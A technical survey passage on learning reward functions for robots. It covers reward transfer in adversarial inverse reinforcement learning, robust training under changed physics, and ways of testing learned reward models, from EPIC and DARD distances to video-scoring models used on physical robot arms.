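### The rank condition

Later researchers often got poor transfer from AIRL, and some blamed the requirement that all states be linked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a condition on the transition matrix $P$ instead. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $P$ is the probability that the expert moves from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step. With $I$ as the identity matrix and $|S|$ as the number of states, the condition is

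$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I) = |S|-1$$

This means that only a constant function has the same expected value after one step as it has now, whatever the current state. They give an example that satisfies the older condition and fails the new one:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The agent can reach all three states from the middle one, so they are linked. But a function with the values 0, 1 and 2 also keeps its expected value, since the average of the three is 1. The rank is therefore 1 instead of the required 2.

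Neither condition is sufficient when the dynamics are random. Suppose the robot lands in one of three states with equal probability, whichever motor it runs. All the states are linked and the matrix has rank 2, but demonstrations provide no information about the reward because the robot's choices do not affect where it lands. The argument for the rank condition fails here because its equation is solved with the difference between the learned and true rewards set to zero, although that difference is the unknown.

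Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the unknown transition matrix $P$ as random, drawing each row uniformly from all possible sets of probabilities. They proved that the condition holds with high probability when there are many states. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, one singular value of $P-I$ was zero and the rest were close to 1, consistent with the proof.

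A flat distribution describes a robot poorly, however. On average it makes every state equally likely to come next, but a walking robot can only move to a posture close to its current one. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also allowed for a few obstacles that rule out some transitions, but most of the matrix is still unrestricted. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect transfer on a physical robot.

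### The effect of the policy optimiser

The experiments in both 2024 papers provide better evidence. They used three transfers between mazes and two changes to the ant, disabling its front legs and doubling its leg length. They also varied the algorithm that trained the policy, both in the original setting, where AIRL learns the reward, and in the changed setting, where a new policy is trained on that reward.

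Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, even though SAC imitated the expert better in the original setting. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a reward will transfer. Training time also mattered, because the maze rewards had settled by 4 million steps but the ant's reward took about 9 million.

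The two papers explain SAC's failure differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame its entropy bonus. They assume that the expert maximises the true reward without such a bonus, and show that the reward learned with SAC then contains the extra term

$$\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\ln \pi^*(a'\mid s')\big]$$

where α is the weight of the bonus and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. This term depends on how the expert acted under the old physics. But the reward that AIRL gives the agent already includes $-\ln\pi$, which acts as an entropy bonus with any optimiser, so SAC adds a second bonus to an existing one.

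Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame SAC's use of old experience. They argue that correcting for the difference between the old and current policies makes the updates noisier, which disturbs the reward. Their calculation assumes that the algorithm weights each experience by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, which SAC does not normally do.

TD3 could help distinguish between these explanations, because it reuses old experience but has no entropy bonus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried it, but vanishing gradients hampered imitation in the original setting. The choice of optimiser affects transfer in these tests, but the reason remains uncertain.

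### A discriminator that cannot predict the next state

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tried to remove the influence of the old physics from the reward without limiting the reward to states. Their method, DARL, uses separate encoders to turn the state and the action into short codes, and the discriminator receives only these codes.

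Another network tries to predict the next state from the codes. The encoders are penalised if this network predicts the real next state better than one taken from another transition. In the three-state example, the discriminator would then have trouble learning that motor 1 leads to the dock, so it could not easily build that fact into the reward.

DARL also addresses forgetting in the discriminator, a problem unrelated to physics. As the discriminator adapts to the latest policy, it may stop recognising earlier, worse ones. In a GAIL run on HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues found that the final discriminators gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour. A new policy starts with poor behaviour, so such a reward misdirects its training from the beginning. DARL therefore saves a copy of the discriminator every five iterations and averages the rewards from all the copies. A single run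 of 500 iterations produces an ensemble of about 100 discriminators.

In 2022, Luo and colleagues tested DARL on four MuJoCo robots under changed gravity. They drew 20 gravity values between −18.0 and −5.3 and picked one for each episode. To evaluate a learned reward, they trained a policy on it and measured the fraction of policy updates in which the learned and true returns moved in the same direction. Random guessing gives about 0.5.

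| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL | GAIL with stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker2D | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward also earned true returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward, while the other learned rewards failed to train a policy. The measure counts a tiny reversal as heavily as a collapse, and each reward is tested on a different series of policies. DARL still led every other method by at least 0.2 on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Its lead was much smaller on Hopper, where VAIL, a version of GAIL that limits the information passing through the discriminator, scored 0.87.

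Without the penalty on predicting the next state, DARL could train a policy on HalfCheetah under normal gravity but not under changed gravity. Saving discriminators more often generally improved the results. However, too large a penalty also removed information that the reward needed. This is hard to avoid in running tasks, because the true reward depends on forward speed, and speed helps to predict where the robot will be next. DARL has no theorem for choosing the size of the penalty.

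### Demonstrations under more than one physics

Another approach is to collect demonstrations under different physics. In the three-state example, an expert with the old cables runs motor 1 and an expert with the swapped cables runs motor 2. The shaped reward explains only the first choice, so the second demonstration rules it out.

Learning a reward under one set of dynamics does not, in general, guarantee that it will work under another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for learning methods that cannot distinguish between rewards with the same average over the possible next states under the old dynamics. Such methods cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies for any different dynamics. For instance, if a robot never slips from a certain posture on the old floor, the demonstrations do not constrain the reward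 for slipping from it. A related result shows that methods that cannot rule out reward shaping cannot guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, because shaping built for one value of γ does not cancel under another.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a learned reward can transfer to new dynamics. Two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics are enough for transfer to any dynamics. With one expert, a separate condition guarantees transfer only to small changes in dynamics. The paper also provides an algorithm that learns from a finite number of demonstrations, whereas earlier guarantees assumed complete knowledge of the experts' policies.

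*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration, because demonstrations take effort to collect. The learner first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the dynamics that should reduce its remaining uncertainty. The paper's guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and the rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on how many dynamics are available. In experiments, the method needed far fewer demonstrations. It requires an expert who can perform well under each chosen dynamics, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than with a physical robot.

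Ideal Bradley-Terry comparisons avoid part of this problem because they rule out shaping. But new physics can make transitions possible that no labeller has judged.

### When the demonstrator and the learner have different physics

AIRL assumes that the physics is the same in the expert's demonstrations and in reward learning. But an expert may operate a real robot while the agent trains in an imperfect simulator. The agent then has to infer a reward from behaviour that suited a different body or floor. For example, an expert who takes short steps because the floor is slippery may appear to prefer short steps.

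*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) addresses this problem for finite MDPs. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, extended its approach to continuous control and changed where the policy has to work:

| Method | Expert's physics | Physics in which the final policy trains | Physics in which it is tested |
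|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL transfer | Old | New | New |
| Robust inverse reinforcement learning (2020) | Expert's own | Learner's own | Learner's own |
| Robust learning from observation (2022) | Real | Simulated | Real |

The 2022 method gives the agent only the expert's states, not the torques. A discriminator compares the agent's state transitions with the expert's, and the agent earns a high reward when the two are similar. If the simulator has the wrong mass or friction, the torques that reproduce the expert's movements there may be wrong for the real robot.

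To prepare the agent for changed physics, Viano and colleagues train an opponent alongside it. At each step, the agent's action takes effect with probability α; otherwise, the opponent's action replaces it. With α = 0.95, the opponent controls about 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The agent and the discriminator train as before, while the opponent learns to make the agent's movements look unlike the expert's.

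Training against the opponent is equivalent to training for the worst case over the dynamics

$$\alpha\,T_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b\mid s)\,T_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,b)$$

for every possible opponent policy $\pi_{\text{opp}}$. This needs only one simulator, unlike methods that train across many simulators with different physics.

Viano and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Walker, Hopper, Swimmer and a double pendulum. The expert supplied ten demonstrations under standard physics. The agent then trained in simulators with between half and twice the standard mass or joint friction, and was tested under standard physics. With a suitable α, it did better than an agent trained by the same method without an opponent. It also did better when the physics differed between the expert's demonstrations, the training and the test.

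This improvement probably comes from practice in recovering from bad actions. The uncertainty set does not explain it, because every dynamics in the set gives the simulator's own next state a probability of at least α. In a deterministic simulator, a heavier robot almost never lands in exactly that state, so its physics lies outside the set for any α above zero.

Choosing α also required some access to the test physics. Viano and colleagues tried eight values, including 1, which removes the opponent, and used the best value for each change in physics. Choosing the best value from only three training runs per setting can exaggerate the benefit, although they report a check that found no such bias. An opponent that was too strong made the agent overcautious. For cases where the test physics isn't available for tuning, they suggest running a safe policy in both the simulator and the real environment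 and comparing the trajectories to estimate the simulator's error.

### Retraining or one robust policy

AIRL keeps the learned reward and retrains the policy after the physics changes. Robust training instead prepares one policy in advance for a range of physics. Retraining needs new trials, which may be slow or dangerous on a damaged robot. A robust policy can be used immediately, but it gives up some performance under any one set of physics to work across the range.

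Without information about which of the two sets of cables it has, a robot can do no better than choose each motor half the time. Its expected true return is then 4.5 with either set, while a robot retrained on the true reward gets 9.

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) tested worst-case training in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They modified MPO, a standard algorithm for continuous control, so that its critic uses the target

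$$y = r + \gamma\min_{p\in U}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\,[V(s')]$$

where $U$ is a set of possible dynamics. On nine MuJoCo domains with altered physics, both this version and a milder one that averages over the dynamics did better than ordinary MPO. Robust methods still had serious weaknesses in Gu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark.

The minimum in the target covers only the next state and leaves the reward $r$ unchanged. So if $r$ is wrong, the policy learns to earn the wrong reward reliably. In the three-state example, the shaped reward gives motor 1 a return of 0 and motor 2 a return of −9 with either set of cables, so robust training chooses motor 1. This choice looks perfectly robust because its learned return stays the same when the cables change, but its true return falls from 9 to 0.

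A robot rewarded for leaning forward has the same problem. Robust training would teach it to lean forward on ice, on gravel and with a heavy load. An agent that plans with a learned model of the physics could gain this robustness after training by planning for the worst of several models, but it would still optimize the wrong reward.

### Changing the goal and the physics together

Most of these experiments change only the physics, but Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, also change the goal. Their method encodes the robot's observations twice, once for the dynamics and once for the goal. Training encourages each encoding to stay the same when the other factor changes. The method can then combine a goal learned under one set of dynamics with a different set.

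On continuous control tasks and a simulated robot, ConTraIRL transferred rewards to new combinations of goal and dynamics with limited supervision in the new setting. It outperformed earlier methods for transferable rewards and contrastive imitation. But a new goal is a different task, not a corrupted version of the old one, so these results do not show how a faulty reward performs under new physics.

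Researchers could test that by training four policies, one for each combination of correct or corrupted reward and old or new physics. Suppose the policy trained with the correct reward scores 90 under the old physics and 70 under the new, while the one trained with the corrupted reward scores 80 under the old. If the two harms added up, training with the corrupted reward under the new physics would give a score of 60. A score of 20 would mean that the two problems make each other worse, for instance because the new physics leads the robot into postures that the reward model overrates.

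## Tests of the reward model itself, in simulation and on robots

Training four policies for every reward model is slow, so developers usually begin with a faster check. They hold back some of the labelled pairs, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it scores the preferred clip in a held-back pair higher than the other clip.

### Why held-out accuracy is a weak test

The held-back pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so the check covers only behaviour that somebody has already judged, and a policy trained on the reward may behave differently. Accuracy also depends only on the order of each pair, so a reward model that scores a fall barely below a steady walk is still counted as correct. Fluri and colleagues proved that low error on the data can occur together with high regret. Tien, He and colleagues found this pattern in three simulated robot tasks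 in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022).

In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm. The researchers recorded 324 trajectories by mixing different amounts of random action into an expert's behaviour. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of trajectories correctly, and trained a reward network on the labels. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

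| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned return, first policy | Learned return, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the failing policies collected more of the learned reward than the successful ones did, so weak optimisation cannot explain the failures.

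In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Higher speed went with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The optimiser then raised the speed far beyond anything in the data. In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings. The network learned to reward signed rather than absolute distance, as if 10 centimetres in front of the mouth scored −10, the mouth 0 and 10 centimetres behind it +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

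Training the reward model on more labels of the same kind did not reliably improve the policy. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326, the reward model's held-out accuracy on Reacher rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43. In Feeding, however, the success rate rose from 6% to 60%.

Reward models trained on recorded scores can have the same weakness. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which a learned reward closely matched the true one on its training transitions. In a modified version of that grid world, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and earned a true return of zero.

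### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In preference learning, the policy and the reward model usually train together, so a good final policy does not prove that the final reward model is good. The policy may have learned mostly from earlier versions of the reward model. A retraining test freezes the final reward model, trains a randomly initialised policy on it, and scores that policy on the true reward.

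*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* applied this test to HalfCheetah in 2023. A simulated teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, and the original policy trained with SAC between rounds. The researchers varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of labels fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. When the original policies trained longer, they earned more true reward, but the new policies trained on the resulting reward models earned less.

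The researchers suggest that the labels became too one-sided after long training. Nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, and few showed the stage between stumbling and running, which a new policy has to pass through first. The original policy had already passed through that stage, so it did not need an accurate reward there. Luo and colleagues' adversarial discriminators failed in a similar way when they stopped recognising earlier, worse behaviour. However, longer training did not cause relearning failures in a small grid world, and the HalfCheetah experiment covers only one robot with a simple true reward.

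A retraining test can also fail because the optimiser does not find a policy that scores well on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy on a reward model with 99.7% validation accuracy. The policy earned a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the policy trained on the true reward also scored higher on the learned reward, by 816 to 191, so the optimiser had missed a policy that did well on both. Researchers can detect this problem by scoring a known good policy on the learned reward.

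Passing a retraining test shows that one algorithm can learn the task from scratch with the frozen reward, under one set of dynamics. The test may miss errors that a stronger optimiser would find, or that only matter on a different floor. Training several new policies is better than training one, because only some of them may reach a hard-to-reach state that the model wrongly rewards. The final score also requires either the true reward or people who can judge the new policy.

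### Changing the inputs

Another test changes what the reward model receives as input and measures how the resulting policy changes. Tien and colleagues started with distractor features, which have no effect on the true reward. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the torques, but the network also received joint angles and angular velocities. The policy's performance improved almost in proportion to the number of these features they removed. The reward model's held-out accuracy improved only slightly, so it was a weak indicator of the problem.

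Removing distractors did not help in Feeding. The misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs because the true reward depends on it. The model had learned the wrong effect for that input.

The label-noise tests used four of B-Pref's imperfect teachers, including one that reversed 10% of labels at random. The policies became much worse while held-out accuracy stayed high. With two of the teachers, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. One of these two chose labels according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, and under 3% of its labels were wrong. In another comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Label filters designed for such mistakes therefore need to be tested on the final policy's performance as well as the reward model's accuracy.

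Hiding information from the reward model had the largest effect. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot had enough information to do the task and failed because the reward model lacked the information needed to evaluate it.

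A proper scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move far enough from its last contact point and not press too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

They also tried two fixes. The first trained a network to distinguish the labelled data from the policy's behaviour, and penalised the policy for moving away from the data. The policy learned to exploit this network too, and performance got worse. Laidlaw and colleagues later had better results with a similar penalty, perhaps because their network kept training alongside the policy. The second fix added labels on the policy's new behaviour over 50 rounds, but the policies still performed poorly.

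Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks around misleading correlations. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. The water is still when the agent stops at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The agent can then collect that reward by standing still anywhere. In other tasks, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of the training episodes, but not in the test.

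Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, selects the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the reward, and a person then places it in a sorted list. If the list already holds 15 trajectories, four well-chosen comparisons can place the next one, and its position gives labels for all 15 new pairs. In a task with lava, IMPEC's average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The gain in a fetching task was small (10.6 to 11.5), and every method did badly at finding a door. Chen and colleagues tested little label noise. One wrong answer could put a trajectory in the wrong part of the list and create many false labels, so their result may not hold with careless labellers.

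Input tests can show whether a reward model depends on a particular feature, but they miss features that nobody thought to change. Tien and colleagues also calculated how the learned reward responds to a small change in each input, which can suggest what to test. In the Feeding task, moving the spoon backwards raised the reward even after the spoon had passed the mouth.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

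In a simulator, researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. A simple difference would be misleading, because shaping and rescaling change the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in 2020 to remove both effects. It works as follows:

1. For each state $s$, calculate $m(s)$, the average reward for leaving $s$ with a random action and landing in a random state. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states.
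2. Replace each reward with a canonical version from which shaping has cancelled out:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

3. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a set of transitions with weights, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over it.
4. Convert the correlation into a distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are the same up to a positive scale factor and a constant, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

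In the example of the robot with two motors, a charging dock and a corner, let γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step in the dock, so $m$ is 0 at the start, 1 in the dock and 0 in the corner, and $\bar m$ is 1/3. Moving from the start to the dock therefore has a canonical reward of 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.6. The learned reward is −9 for running motor 2 at the start and 0 for everything else. Its $m$ is −4.5 at the start and 0 elsewhere, and its $\bar m$ is −1.5, so the same move has a canonical reward of 0 + 0 + 4.5 + 1.35 = 5.85.

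| Move, with the old cables | Canonical true reward | Canonical learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Motor 1, start to dock | 0.6 | 5.85 |
| Motor 2, start to corner | −0.3 | −3.15 |
| Stay in the dock | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Stay in the corner | −0.3 | 1.35 |

With equal weight on the four moves, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. Swapping the cables changes the set of possible transitions but not the learned reward. The first two true values then change places while the learned values stay the same, so the correlation becomes −0.71 and the distance 0.92.

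Tien and colleagues found that the coverage distribution also affected EPIC distances in their robot tasks. On the labelled data, a large reward network was closer to the true reward than a small one (0.21 versus 0.23), but on the states that the trained policies visited, it was further away (0.71 versus 0.60). Label noise in Feeding produced a similar reversal. The reward model that could not observe the food was about 0.7 from the true reward on either distribution, so EPIC did detect that flaw.

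A larger EPIC distance does not necessarily mean a worse policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports that, in a small grid world, the distance grew as the original policy trained for longer, but new policies did not get worse.

### Possible and impossible transitions

The averages in EPIC's first step include impossible transitions, even when the coverage distribution contains only possible ones. A learned reward model has no data on these impossible transitions, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Suppose a reward model is exactly right for everything the robot can do but gives 9 points for an impossible jump from the corner back to the start. The false value changes $m$ for the corner and raises the EPIC distance from 0 to 0.75, even though a policy trained on this reward would be perfect.

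Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) uses a model of the physics to choose the next states in the averages:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state it leads to from $s$, and $S''$ is a state it leads to from $s'$. Shaping still cancels, and DARD then uses the same correlation as EPIC. The last term can still pair two states with no transition between them, such as the corner and the dock, but both are at most two steps from where the robot started.

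| Learned reward | EPIC, old cables | EPIC, swapped cables | DARD, old cables | DARD, swapped cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus shaping from the actual next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping with the old cables built in | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| True reward plus 9 points for an impossible jump | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

DARD is more accurate than EPIC for each set of cables, but only for the physics in its model. If a repair let the robot drive from the corner back to the start, a robot trained on the third reward could shuttle between the two and collect 9 false points every other step, instead of 1 point per step in the dock. DARD with the old physics gives this reward a distance of 0, while EPIC gives a warning. A designer who expects the physics to change should calculate DARD for each plausible physics or accept some false alarms from EPIC.

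### From distance to regret

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of the best policy for the learned reward, even under different dynamics. The bound grows with the ratio of how often a policy makes some transition to how often the coverage distribution includes it. If new physics allows a transition that the distribution leaves out, the result gives no bound.

STARC metrics (standardised reward comparison), which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, fix the dynamics and bound regret from both sides. They also remove shaping and scale, and they ignore differences that average out over the possible next states. Take any two policies where $\pi_2$ scores at least as well as $\pi_1$ on the learned reward. For a STARC distance $d$, the true reward lost by choosing $\pi_2$ satisfies

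$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

where $U$ depends on the dynamics and the chosen metric but not on the two rewards. There is also a matching lower bound. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed positive multiple of the same quantity. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large one means that a damaging choice exists, although an optimiser may not make it.

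A simple case shows where the upper bound comes from. If both canonical rewards are rescaled so that their returns span a range of 1, and $d$ is the largest difference between them for any state and action, then every policy's return differs by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$ between the two rewards. Choosing a policy by the learned reward therefore loses at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees a loss below half the range only if $d$ is below 0.0025. For a walker whose discounted returns span 400 points, the two rewards could differ by at most 1 point at every state and action. Nobody can check that everywhere in continuous control, so researchers estimate distances from samples, which can miss a rare false reward.

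A low distance means that the learned reward closely matches the true reward on the transitions and under the physics that the calculation covers. The learned reward may still be wrong on other transitions or under other physics, and an optimiser may be unable to learn from it.

### Scoring videos of physical robots

Nobody can calculate the true reward on a physical robot, so researchers compare reward models with human judgements. Recent work uses vision-language models that score an attempt from a video and an instruction. The main concern is false positives, or high scores for attempts that failed or that a person would reject. Datasets of robot behaviour mostly contain successful demonstrations, so the models have few failures to learn from.

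In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model scored the final result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success), and the researchers compared these scores with correct scores that people had checked. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average absolute error, 0.67, against 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

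A reward model with a low average error can still produce false positives. If 100 failed attempts should all score 1, a model that gives 90 of them a 1 and the other ten a 5 has an average error of 0.4, lower than any of the 22 models. But it scores one failure in ten as a complete success, and a policy could learn to repeat those ten failures.

Lee and colleagues created failures for training by altering successful examples. They changed a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot appeared to have failed at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short. Training without either kind of example raised the error of their 4-billion-parameter model on the full benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45. But on RoboArena, the part of the benchmark that contains real attempts, including natural failures, the error was 0.81 with the artificial examples and 0.80 without them. The improvement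 came from the rest of the benchmark, where the failures were made in the same way as the artificial training examples. The results are therefore weak evidence that artificial failures teach a model to recognise real ones.

Changing the instruction can also create false negatives. *CounterAlign* (2026) notes that two instructions can share the same correct movements, so labelling every changed example as a failure adds systematic errors. Its method instead treats these examples as a mixture of successes and failures.

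In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million trajectories, including real failures. Nobody has to decide how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment, because the model learns only that a successful attempt at the same task was better. They tested the model on robots and scenes outside the training data, and measured how well its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

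| Training | Progress on successful videos (correlation) | Order of attempts (τ) | Average score gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.31 means 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The first column shows whether the score rises steadily during a successful video, a common test of such models. That column hardly changed, so a developer using only this test would have missed the whole benefit of the failed attempts.

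Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 30 successful and 70 failed attempts by a robot arm. Robometer's average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model. An F1 score does not show the false positive rate. If success is the class to detect, a model with an overall score of 0.81 could have accepted none of the failures or about 20% of them.

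In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models overrate bad behaviour and that developers need more recordings of it. They compared three reward models with human evaluators on 723 RoboArena tasks and counted how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the evaluator. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

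Ranking accuracy counts underrated good attempts and overrated bad ones equally, so these figures do not show how many errors were false positives. The evidence for overrating comes from individual videos. In one, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. The ranking method may also have added errors, because it sums the rewards over all frames, so a slow failure could outscore a quick success.

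Tian and colleagues also added examples of failure to the prompt for GVL, which uses GPT-5 to score frames. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failure raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the gain on a new task might be smaller.

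One objection is that more videos would not solve the problem, because cameras cannot record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people recognised these failures without such information. That answers the objection for failures people can see, but not for excessive strain on a motor. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss a weak grip until the object slips.

A reward model that agrees with people about recorded videos can judge the kinds of attempts in the test set. But this test, like held-out accuracy in simulation, can miss behaviour that appears only after a policy has trained on the model's scores.

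### Training policies on physical robots

Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm on two tasks outside their dataset, using a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows its success over 20 trials of each task.

| Reward | Placing a toy on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
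| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The model with the lower error on videos also produced the better policies. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between held-out accuracy and policy success. Tien and colleagues' results seem to contradict this finding, but the experiments differ in two ways. Lee and colleagues compared reward models at different stages of training, including an untrained one, so their quality varied widely, whereas all of Tien and colleagues' main reward models were more than 90% accurate. The robot policies also started out competent, which probably kept their behaviour closer to the reward model's data. Held-out accuracy may therefore help to reject poor reward models, but not to choose between good ones.

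Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on another arm. The reward model also ended an attempt when it classified it as successful. On a one-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake.

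With 20 trials, 85% and 55% are 17 and 11 successes, so chance could explain part of that gap. These tests show that a reward model can improve a particular policy on a particular task. They may miss faults that take longer to exploit, since the one-stage policy trained for at most 45 minutes. The success rate also doesn't measure how the robot completed the task, so a robot that hits a bowl on the way may still count as successful.
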